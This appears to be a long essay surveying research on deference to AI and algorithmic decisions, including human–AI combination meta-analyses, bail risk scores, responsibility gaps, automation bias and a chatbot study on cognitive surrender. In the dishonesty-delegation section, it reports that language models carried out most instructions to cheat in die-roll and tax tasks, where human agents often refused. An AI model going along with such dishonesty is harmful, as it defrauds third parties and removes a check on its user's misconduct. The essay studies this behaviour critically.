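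Overriding the machine gains little here. Suppose that 20 cases in every 100 belong to the class in which the person is right 95% of the time. She gets 19 of them right and the machine gets 18, so overriding it only in those cases raises the total from 90 to 91. Her 70% average means that she is right only about 64% of the time in the other 80 cases. If she mistakes ten of those for her speciality and overrides the machine there too, she gets about six right where the machine would have got nine. The total then drops to about 88, which is lower than the 90 she would have got by never overriding the machine.

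The machine and the person may also tend to err on the same cases. Software trained on doctors' diagnoses can pick up the doctors' mistakes, and a blurred scan can mislead both the software and the doctor. In the table, the machine is right 90% of the time and the person 70%, while the share of cases where both are wrong varies.

| Both wrong | They disagree | Machine right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
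|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of cases | 40% | 75% | 100% |
| 3% (independent errors) | 34% | 79% | 95% |
| 8% | 24% | 92% | 89% |
| 10% | 20% | 100% | 88% |

Correlation between the person's and the machine's errors never changes whom to follow, because the cases where only the machine is right always outnumber those where only the person is right by *m* − *p*, here 20 in every 100. But the more errors they share, the less weight the person's objection deserves, because she mostly objects when the machine is right. Agreement also becomes less reassuring. With independent errors, a matching second opinion raises confidence in the machine's answer from 90% to 95%, but in the bottom row it lowers confidence slightly.

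A person can therefore be useful even if the machine's answer always overrides theirs. A hospital that has software and a doctor read each scan separately could send the disagreements to a third reader, who would see about a third of the scans and most of the mistakes. This only works if the doctor reads the scan before seeing the software's answer.

### Epistemic authority and preemption

Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for a person when it is so much more reliable than that person on a subject that its judgement is a strong reason to believe. They disagree about what the person should then do with their own reasons. On the preemption view, which Linda Zagzebski has defended for human authorities, the authority's judgement should replace those reasons rather than be added to them.

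The main argument for preemption is that if a source is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by always adopting its answer. In the example above, a person who always follows the machine is right 90% of the time. If she follows it in a random three quarters of their disagreements and trusts herself in the rest, she is right 85% of the time. Giving her own view some weight leads to five more mistakes in every hundred cases, even though it feels more responsible.

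In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange asks whether this applies to machines. He argues that some AI systems can count as artificial epistemic authorities, at least if authority depends on reliability and not on having beliefs. He then sets out a position he calls AI preemptionism, which holds that users should replace their own reasons with the output of such a system. The case for doing so is in some ways stronger than with human experts, because software doesn't get tired and gives more reproducible answers. Lange adds that AI systems work without social or economic pressures. This is harder to accept, since the companies that build them are under economic pressure.

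Lange still rejects AI preemptionism, partly because he thinks it encourages uncritical deference. No authority considers everything, and a user may know something relevant that the system never received. She might ask a human expert about it, but assume that a system with an impressive record has already taken her reasons into account. Lange calls this attitude an "AI infallibility bias".

He also worries that people who have learned to trust a bad authority find it hard to reassess it, and that AI systems can make this worse by shaping what their users see. Someone who relies on one system for her news, her medical advice and her opinion of the system itself has few independent ways to find out that it is unreliable.

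Lange's remaining worry is that users can't see when the machine is failing. A patient may notice a doctor who is out of her depth hesitating or contradicting herself, but Lange writes that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt and offer no accessible reasoning. This is truer of software that outputs only a score than of today's chatbots, which often express doubt and explain their answers at length. But signs of doubt only help if they appear more often when the answer is wrong. A doctor who drops her own reasoning and adopts an unexplained diagnosis also has no reasons for it, and so has nothing to check the next diagnosis against.

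A preemptionist can fairly reply to the first objection that a user may do best to follow the machine every time, without thinking it infallible, if she can't tell which of its answers are wrong, like the loan officer with her software. The other two objections are harder to answer this way, because they concern how a user would discover that the machine's accuracy had fallen from 90% to 60%.

Lange's own "total evidence" view is that a user should treat the system's output as one reason among others, and should defer to it unless one of four conditions holds: the question is outside the area in which people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

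Lange's view is closer to preemptionism than it sounds. If the system is outside its area or keeps making errors, it has arguably stopped being an authority, so a preemptionist would stop deferring too. Where none of the conditions holds, Lange's user adopts the answer outright, which is hard to distinguish from letting it replace her own reasons. The two views differ mainly over the last condition, which covers Professor Glotz's broken leg.

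Lange's wording of that condition seems too generous. A judge almost always knows something that a risk score leaves out, such as how the defendant looked in court, and the bail study suggests that such impressions often make predictions worse. It would be useful to add Meehl's test, under which a judge should depart from the software only for the kinds of reasons that have improved predictions in the past. Someone would then have to keep a record of her overrides and how they turned out.

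Lange concedes that few current AI systems meet the standard for authority. He thinks some medical imaging systems come close, when hospitals have rigorously validated them for a narrow task and doctors have a way to question odd results. He also thinks looking for exceptions would help experts keep their skills.

Others would go much further and let AI guide people's moral choices. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* describes their case in order to criticise it. The argument is that people neglect large numbers of distant victims, rely on moral intuitions that evolved for small tribes, and fail to coordinate or even to satisfy their own preferences, so a system that did better on all this would have a claim to their obedience.

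Cosmos Institute mostly objects that working out how to live is part of a good life. It also argues that the view contradicts itself, because people who are so confused about morality can hardly be confident that a machine should maximise expected value on their behalf. The track-record argument is also weaker for moral questions. Burgess could count how many parolees reoffended, but nobody has a list of correct moral answers that could show a machine is right 90% of the time.

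### What happens when people and machines decide together

Most institutions would rather have a person use AI than rely on either alone. This ought to work well, since each could catch some of the other's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, tested the idea by pooling 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how people performed alone, how AI performed alone and how the two performed together.

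The combinations of people and AI did 0.64 better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. These figures are Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Results varied a great deal between experiments and depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better to begin with. Where people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 worse than the AI's alone.

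Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and people with AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

Participants also had plenty to gain in the hotel task. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, at least one of them would have been right about 88% of the time. But the participants couldn't tell which answer was correct, and they would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time, as a preemptionist would advise.

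The 2026 update in *AutoAnalysis* found much the same with newer systems, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations were 0.53 ahead of people alone. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they were 0.35 behind whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples by hand, so individual figures may contain errors. Still, the two analyses reached the same main finding from largely separate sets of experiments.

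These averages don't show that involving a person always makes decisions worse. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is only one way to organise the work. The update found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and finds that most experiments lacked features that would help participants learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. Combinations did somewhat better where participants got this feedback, though the difference is tentative. A radiologist who uses the same software for years and sees biopsy results might learn where it fails, which someone who uses it for an hour in an experiment can't do.

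*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* makes a similar point about medicine. In the four settings where AI beat the unaided experts, experts working with the AI did no better than the AI alone. The paper explains that this can happen when experts don't recognise the broken-leg cases in which the AI is wrong. In another setting, endoscopy, the combination succeeded. An expert who sometimes corrects the machine improves on it only if the right corrections gain more than the mistaken ones lose.

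### Whether the accuracy figures mean what they seem to

All these arguments depend on knowing whether the person or the system is more accurate, and this is hard to establish when human decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They could assume that he would have behaved like a released defendant with the same file, but the judge may have jailed him because of something that wasn't in the file.

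Kleinberg and colleagues could solve part of this problem because the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient and strict judges therefore saw similar defendants, and the lenient judges released some defendants like those the strict judges jailed. The researchers used the behaviour of these released defendants to estimate what would have happened if the strict judges had been more lenient. They had no such evidence for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so they tested a range of assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved.

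The Wisconsin trial used randomness differently. The judge saw the risk score in some cases but not others, chosen at random, so the same proportion of each group would have behaved well if released without cash bail. That proportion is unknown. Subtracting the proportion who were released without cash bail and behaved well, which can be counted, gives the proportion who wrongly faced cash bail. The unknown proportion cancels out when the researchers compare the two groups. The score never decided a case alone, so the method gives only a range of possible error rates for it, but that range was narrow enough to show that the score would have done worse than the judge on two of the three outcomes.

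Unobserved outcomes make it difficult, but not impossible, to compare human judgement with a system's, and the same difficulty applies to claims that humans judge better. A judge who jails someone never finds out whether he would have been harmless, so she can easily overestimate her own judgement.

A more serious problem is that software may accurately predict the wrong outcome. Many risk scores predict whether police will arrest someone again, but police never hear about many crimes, and an arrest also depends on how many officers patrol a neighbourhood. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies of missed court dates, which courts record regardless of what the police do.

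Judges may also care about things the software doesn't predict. A judge who releases a high-risk shoplifter and jails a lower-risk man accused of violence may be predicting badly, or she may consider violence worse. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found that every category of crime could fall, including violent crime. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed their data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report. He estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions with software was an improvement where these mistakes occurred, but whether replacing all of their decisions would help depended on what one values. This supports deferring to software in some cases but gives little support to handing over every decision.

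Solove and Matsumi make the more basic objection that machines decide in a fundamentally different way from people, rather than in the same way with fewer mistakes, so the two aren't comparable. Software favours what can be measured, whereas people can bring emotion to a decision, as Weizenbaum also stressed, and can make an exception when a rule would be unjust. Many decisions also have no correct answer against which to judge accuracy. Even after a court has settled the factual question of whether a defendant committed the crime, how long he should spend in prison depends on what punishment is for.

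Two methods can differ in kind and still be comparable. A thermometer and a mother's hand work very differently, yet both can be used to check whether a child has a fever, and the thermometer does it better. But a temperature reading alone can't settle whether the child should go to school. Meehl's evidence concerns questions like whether the child has a fever, and Solove and Matsumi are right that many official decisions are more like whether to send the child to school. Sentencing and university admissions involve predictions, but even good predictions aren't enough to decide them.

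They also argue that accuracy is often impossible to assess, because predictions change the future. A long sentence given to a man because software rated him dangerous may make him more dangerous. This is a real difficulty, but it applies equally to a judge's predictions, and courts will keep making predictions with or without software.

Solove and Matsumi criticize combining people and machines, citing studies in which people overlook an algorithm's errors and depart from its advice in ways that make the result less accurate. They take this as a reason to be cautious about bringing in machines. It is just as much a reason to let the machine answer alone when the question is a narrow prediction and the machine has the better record.

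A court could try to defer to an algorithm's prediction and make the rest of the decision itself. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to use COMPAS, a commercial risk score, reasoning that it gave the judge "more complete information". Solove and Matsumi reply that a precise-looking score draws attention away from how much the risk of reoffending should count. A careful judge can resist this by deciding how much weight that risk deserves before she looks at the score.

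## The view that the machine's authority covers for human choices

Some people think that humans still make the important choices and then cite the machine's output as though nobody had chosen anything. Critics and defenders of delegation, by contrast, mostly agree that machines are taking over decisions people used to make.

Latsis (2020) and his co-author warn in The Conversation that companies and public bodies may adopt AI to protect themselves from blame. Bureaucracies have long let individuals blame the rules or their superiors, and AI gives the superiors something to blame too. The complaint is older than today's AI. The International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences (2008) reports critics' claim that numbers let decision-makers avoid personal responsibility.

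### From design to refusal letter

Suppose a bank builds software to score applications for £5,000 loans, and it refuses one to Carla, who earns most of her money working in hotels over the summer.

The bank's managers have to decide what the software should predict. They want to know who will be a bad customer, but the software can only learn from what the bank has recorded, so they have it predict who will fall 90 days behind on payments. Carla tends to fall behind in winter and catch up by June. If the managers had counted only borrowers who never repaid, her predicted risk would have been lower.

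Analysts then choose the data. The bank only knows how people behaved if it lent to them, so if its loan officers used to avoid seasonal workers, the software has few of them to learn from. The analysts also decide whether to include records from a recession and whether to consider how often an applicant has moved house.

The software puts Carla's risk at 13%. Whether this is too high depends on the bank's prices. Suppose it earns £400 on a loan that goes well and loses £3,000 on average when a borrower falls 90 days behind. It breaks even at the risk *p* where

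400 × (1 − *p*) = 3,000 × *p*

This gives *p* = 400/3,400, or about 11.8%, so the bank refuses her. If it charged enough interest to earn £500 on each good loan, the break-even risk would be 14.3%, and an applicant with a 13% risk would get the loan.

The managers could also have sent everyone between 10% and 15% to a loan officer, who might have asked Carla about her winters, but decided this would cost too much. Finally, somebody drafts a letter telling her that her application did not meet the bank's automated scoring criteria. The letter is true but leaves out everything she might want to dispute. She could say much more in response if the bank admitted it had chosen not to lend to people who pay late in winter.

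The bank has still delegated some of the judgement. Its managers chose a general policy, but the software weighed Carla's records in ways no manager selected. It may have learned, for instance, that people who move often are riskier, without anyone asking whether that is a good reason to refuse a loan.

### Why officials want rules

The historian Theodore Porter explained in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) why officials might want a choice to look like a calculation. He argued that the pressure on governments to adopt numbers came largely from politics, although people often attribute it to the success of numbers in physics, and that officials turn to strict numerical rules when others distrust their discretion. In a passage quoted in *Testing bibliometric indicators by their prediction of scientists promotions* (2008), he calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide"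 and says it appeals especially to unelected officials.

One of Porter's main examples in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. Porter writes that members of Congress who wanted projects for their districts rarely looked hard at the Corps's calculations. A 1936 law then required the benefits of flood-control projects to exceed their costs, and opponents began to attack the numbers. Electricity companies complained that the Corps ignored how power use varies over the day, and railway companies made it defend its forecasts of freight on waterways.

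The worst fight was with another agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, over who would build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, this depended on whether the dam would do more for irrigation, the Bureau's job, or for flood control, the Corps's job. Each agency measured benefits in its own way, and their results contradicted each other. After more than a decade of open fighting, only uniform methods seemed able to prevent another such dispute, and agencies increasingly recruited academic economists to apply them.

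Each agency in the Kings River dispute had a clear interest in its own figures, which fits the idea that numbers serve as cover. But the uniform methods that followed left both agencies with less freedom. American accountants also lost some freedom to standard methods. In the 1920s and 1930s they argued that a company's figures mislead without expert interpretation, but regulators wanted standard figures and mostly got them. Porter describes the influence of economists who do cost-benefit analysis as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence", because others tolerate it only as long as the economists seem to be following rules.

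Porter's officials therefore rely on numbers for protection partly because others force them to, unlike a manager who buys software to avoid blame. His account also suggests that people with secure authority will resist such rules. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of Pennsylvania judges who left a risk assessment tool unused, offers some support. Almost all the judges described their own discretion as a strength, and one compared using such tools to being a robot. But the study mainly found that the judges ignored the tool because its final version was of no use to them and many knew little about it.

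Porter also does not think impersonal rules are a fraud. In an interview with the developer Adam Florin (Porter and Florin, *The Greatest Number*), he warns against idealising a welfare office where a few people hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. They may favour those close to them, and applicants who seem different are likely to do badly. He would keep the rules but let professionals temper them with discretion. A rule that conceals somebody's choice can still treat people more fairly than the official who would otherwise have decided.

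### From cost-benefit rules to algorithms

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil made a similar case about algorithms in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), which describes models as opinions embedded in mathematics. In one of her examples, the Washington, DC, school district fired a teacher, Sarah Wysocki, in 2011 after a model that estimated how much teachers improved their pupils' test results gave her a low score. Her headteacher and her pupils' parents had praised her. Wysocki suspected that staff at a previous school had corrected pupils' answers, which would have made a normal year with her look like a decline. The district stood by its decision. O'Neil complains that people who challenge such scores need much stronger evidence than the scores rest on.

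This goes beyond Porter, because human choices are easier to hide behind numbers that outsiders can't inspect. The railway companies could question the Corps about its interest rates and freight forecasts, but Wysocki faced the kind of unexplained score that had worried Weizenbaum.

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks studied automated systems used on poor Americans in *Automating Inequality* (2018). In Indiana, the state hired contractors led by IBM to automate applications for food stamps, healthcare and cash benefits. The state then refused about a million applications in three years, 54% more than in the previous three, often because it treated a missing document as a failure to cooperate. Eubanks argues that such systems give people enough distance from the poor to make choices they would find hard to make face to face.

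Research on child welfare partly supports this. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) finds that structured risk assessments can conceal caseworkers' biases. According to *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), families often tell caseworkers little because they see them as representatives of the state. Much of the information is therefore the caseworker's impression of the family. Once she enters that impression on a form, it can come back to her as a risk score that looks independent of her.

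The agency in the 2021 study began using algorithms to track performance measures that federal law required, which is the kind of outside pressure Porter described. Yet 17 of the 20 staff interviewed didn't know about the algorithms, so they can hardly have been using them to avoid blame. If the algorithms protected anyone from blame, they protected the agency or its managers.

A machine gives cover only where other people accept its authority, and that varies a lot. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (2018) reports that, according to public-sector practitioners, police helicopter pilots and police motorcyclists regarded algorithms quite differently. The paper calls it one-dimensional to claim that people increasingly see algorithms as neutral or authoritative. *Trust in Data Science* (2020) found that people in corporate projects had to interpret the numbers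 and work to make them trusted.

### Whether responsibility moves

If people merely use machines as cover for their own choices, they remain responsible for those choices even if the machine appears to have made them. But Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that there may be nobody to hold responsible for what learning machines do.

Matthias starts from the principle that someone is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control. With an ordinary product, the instructions settle who had control. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. A learning machine keeps changing after it is sold, so neither the manufacturer nor the owner can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting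 for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The lift has no defect, since it learns by trial and error and must sometimes make mistakes. Nobody could have predicted this mistake, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame anyone for it.

This argument covers fewer cases than people often suppose. Many of the scores banks and courts use stay fixed between updates, and anyone with access to a nine-factor risk score can predict its output. Matthias also demands a lot of foresight. He says knowing how often lifts perform badly isn't enough to make anyone responsible for a particular failure. But we blame people for risks they know only as frequencies, as when a haulage firm lets its drivers work without sleep.

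Another of Matthias's examples supports the other side. He describes software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, for use in rural areas without a senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. Matthias concludes that the programmer can't justly be held responsible for a false alarm, provided the machine's limitations are known. But the programmer chose to accept more false alarms, and some health authority chose to send software where there was no pathologist. Both choices may have been right, but a patient who receives a false diagnosis can still ask the people who made those choices for their reasons.

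Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the philosophers who have answered Matthias into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept them but aren't worried, and those who are worried. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, is among the doubters. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

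Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that there are too many responsible people. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation. Kiener's rule is that a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and was obliged to guard against that kind of harm, even if she fully met that obligation.

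If software was driving the lorry, the people Kiener thinks could be answerable include the engineers who wrote it, the team who tested it, the compliance officers, the designers of the warning display and the user. The difficulty is then dealing with so many people. This list is a good reply to anyone who thinks nobody is answerable, though it leaves open who deserves blame or who should pay. Having many people answerable can also give each of them cover, because each can truthfully say that her part was small.

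When an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, although the operator may have had little control over what happened.

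In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had given her the tedious job of watching a car that almost always drove itself, and people are bad at such jobs.

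When a credit officer has to approve hundreds of automated recommendations a day, her signature is on any that causes a scandal. The bank can use the software to justify a decision while the customer complains, then blame the officer if the decision turns out to be indefensible.

### Experiments on dishonesty and blame

If machines give people cover, people should behave worse when they can act through one. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with die rolls. Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent per point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. The researchers ran the experiment with 597 people who had no choice about delegating, and again with 801 who could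 choose, and got nearly the same results.

| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting each roll themselves | 95% |
| Telling the program which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without spelling out the lie. Someone who turns the dial towards profit never has to tell the program to report a 2 as a 6. This resembles Porter's way of deciding without seeming to decide, except that these participants had no voters or regulators to satisfy and were presumably protecting their opinion of themselves.

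The 15% honesty rate probably makes the wish to cheat look more common than it was. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have picked it about 14% of the time. However, the result held when the dial's labels were changed. Carelessness also can't explain why so many participants who wrote explicit rules cheated, because a careless person is unlikely to write a consistent set of profitable lies.

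In a further experiment, 390 people wrote plain-language instructions for a human agent and for a language model. They classed about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked the machine for more of it. When Köbis and colleagues repeated this with a tax return, people asked machines to declare 83% of their income and humans 85%. So the machine itself gave little extra cover. The dial made a much bigger difference, and a boss who tells her staff to "do whatever it takes" might get some of the same benefit without a machine.

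The human and AI agents themselves differed far more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. The language models, which dated from 2023 and 2024, carried out about 95% of them in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Newer models may behave differently. Strongly worded bans on the specific kind of cheating reduced it but usually didn't eliminate it.

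An employer who gives a clerk a dishonest instruction runs the risk that he will refuse. If she gives it to software instead, she may lose that check on her own behaviour. The delegation therefore matters even though the intention is entirely hers, which is awkward for the view that machines only provide cover for human choices.

Delegation can make people less selfish, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports for a game where group members risk losing their money unless they contribute enough between them. Two papers from 2026 add more theory than evidence. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* predicts that dishonesty will increase as people use more artificial delegates, and calls for models and experiments on how to prevent it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* uses a mathematical model to show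 that AI which at first makes people cooperate more could eventually make cooperative preferences rarer. The model treats each person's preferences as fixed during an interaction, so it doesn't test whether delegating makes anyone feel less responsible.

For a machine's advice to cover for a choice, other people also have to accept it as an excuse. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested whether they do in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some had read advice from a person or from GPT-4. Then 633 Americans could each spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the decision-makers, who lost three points for every point spent.

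Evaluators punished selfish decision-makers who had received no advice by an average of 5.41 points. They punished those who had followed selfish advice by 4.35 points if it came from a person and 4.33 if it came from the AI. Selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and its source made no difference. People who acted selfishly against good advice received about six points. The evaluators considered selfish decision-makers more responsible after AI advice than after human advice, but didn't punish them more.

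On this evidence, an AI adviser is about as good an excuse as a human one. But Leib and colleagues told the evaluators what each person had chosen and what the advice had been, whereas a bank that cites a score conceals the choice. They also described the AI as similar to predictive text on a phone, not as an expert system with an impressive record. A machine with more authority might have provided a better excuse.

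Earlier studies give mixed evidence on whether algorithms help people avoid blame. In one, people felt less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, which suggests that an employer might escape some anger by letting software make the decision. In another, experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred advice from humans to advice from algorithms, so a manager who only wants someone to blame may be better served by a human adviser.

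### When nobody wanted the outcome

The view that a machine's authority covers for human choices poorly explains a decision that served nobody's interests. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported on software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's cost as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated their needs. Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients it automatically selected for extra care, and would have made up 46.5% without this bias.

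The cover view is right that the mistake lay in a human choice, to predict cost. But there is no sign that anyone made that choice to keep Black patients out, and the hospitals seem to have believed that the scores measured need. Porter allows for this when he writes that claims to objectivity may involve "deliberate or unwitting deception". In his review *In Numbers We Trust*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Jerome Ravetz likewise praises Porter's *Trust in Numbers* for showing how closely awareness and self-deception can mix. But if sincere mistakes count as cover, the view no longer explains much about motives and amounts to little more than the point that people design machines.

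Software faults are even harder for this view to explain. Nobody chose the bugs in Horizon, the accounting system behind the British Post Office's prosecutions. People did choose to treat its figures as proof. But if they did so because they believed the figures, then their faith in the machine is what needs explaining, as the critics of delegation say.

One way to tell whether people believe a number or only use it as cover is to see what they do when it is unfavourable to them. People who want cover will look for a different number, as the two agencies on the Kings River would have done. Believers will accept the number even when it harms their interests, and will be surprised when it turns out to be wrong. Until an unfavourable number appears, the two groups can look identical, and the same organisation may contain both.

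When Obermeyer and his colleagues contacted the software's manufacturer about the error, the company confirmed it in its own data and worked with the team on a version that predicted health as well as cost. This reduced the bias by 84%.

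## Whether people treat AI advice as infallible

Psychologists usually test whether people believe a machine by counting how often they follow its advice when some of that advice is wrong. These experiments began long before chatbots existed, and the early results seem to contradict each other.

### Before chatbots

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a now-standard experiment on automation bias. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a target centred in a simple flight simulator while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced when a gauge or the map required a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

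In *Automation*, written for NASA, Skitka reports that the aid failed on 12 of 100 events. On six of them it gave no prompt, and students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On the other six it gave instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed these instructions an average of 3.92 times, and only one student never followed them.

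Yet these students didn't think the aid infallible. It gave 94% of the alerts it should have, and 94% of its instructions were right, but on average the students put both figures at about 81%. Three of the 40 said it was completely reliable, but even they estimated elsewhere in the questionnaire that it sometimes failed. So the students underestimated the aid's reliability, and still obeyed it when they had better information on the same screen. Skitka told Aviation Today, in *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), that people "like to take short cuts", which makes sense for students who were busy with a joystick. The short cut also improved their results overall. Students with the aid made about 11 more correct responses than the others on the 88 events where it worked, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed.

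Three years later the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues found people more reluctant to use a machine. Nearly 275 students had to spot targets in images, with help from an automated aid or a human one. The students said they preferred the automated aid, but they were more likely to ignore its help than a person's, and they tended to rely on themselves. Dzindolet proposed that people have a "perfect automation schema", an expectation that machines perform almost perfectly. A visible mistake then harms trust in a machine more than trust in a person, because nobody expected the person to be perfect. This is probably the closest idea in psychology to a belief that machines are infallible, and it implies that the belief is fragile.

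Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people will still use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as university admissions officers and predicted from application files how well business students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions more accurately. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, while others saw their own, or both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students. Those who had seen the model's predictions and results were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who forgives her own bad choice of route but stops trusting a GPS that makes the same mistake.

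Other experiments found the opposite preference. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people changed their estimates more in response to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from a person.

These results can all be true. The people who watched Dietvorst's model saw the correct answer after every prediction, so they couldn't miss its mistakes. Skitka's students could discover a false instruction only by checking the gauges or map, and having the aid gave them a reason to stop checking. Logg's participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm fail. People seem to start with a good opinion of a machine, keep it while the mistakes go unnoticed, and lower it sharply when they see the mistakes.

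People's preference for an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and her colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with another person, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when people could use their own judgement instead. Most of Dietvorst's participants chose between the model and their own judgement.

The perfect automation schema doesn't explain everything, though. The students in Skitka's study thought the aid was wrong nearly one time in five and still followed its directions, so knowing that a machine makes mistakes apparently doesn't help people much to notice a particular mistake.

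### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran a similar test with a chatbot. They were looking for "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. Across three experiments, 1,372 people each tried to solve seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

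Participants could consult GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 didn't. Those who had it used it on a little over half of the questions. When they consulted it, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if the advice was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

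People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The last two figures include puzzles on which people never asked it anything.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. It covers only questions where people asked for help, and they probably asked more often when they were stuck. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the tempting one, so some people who seemed to follow the chatbot would have given that answer anyway. The drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. On balance, a faulty chatbot turned what would have been a right answer into a wrong one on about one question in seven.

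The chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it. Some extra confidence was reasonable, since people with the chatbot got slightly more answers right overall. But people who happened to receive more wrong advice weren't significantly less confident than those who received less.

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave limited some participants to 30 seconds per question. On questions without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Hurried people who used the chatbot at least twice answered 71.3% of questions correctly when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. The experiment did not clearly show that hurrying made people worse at telling good advice from bad. In the pooled data from all three experiments, however, hurried people who got wrong advice overruled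 it and reached the right answer 6.2% of the time, compared with 19.7% for participants as a whole.

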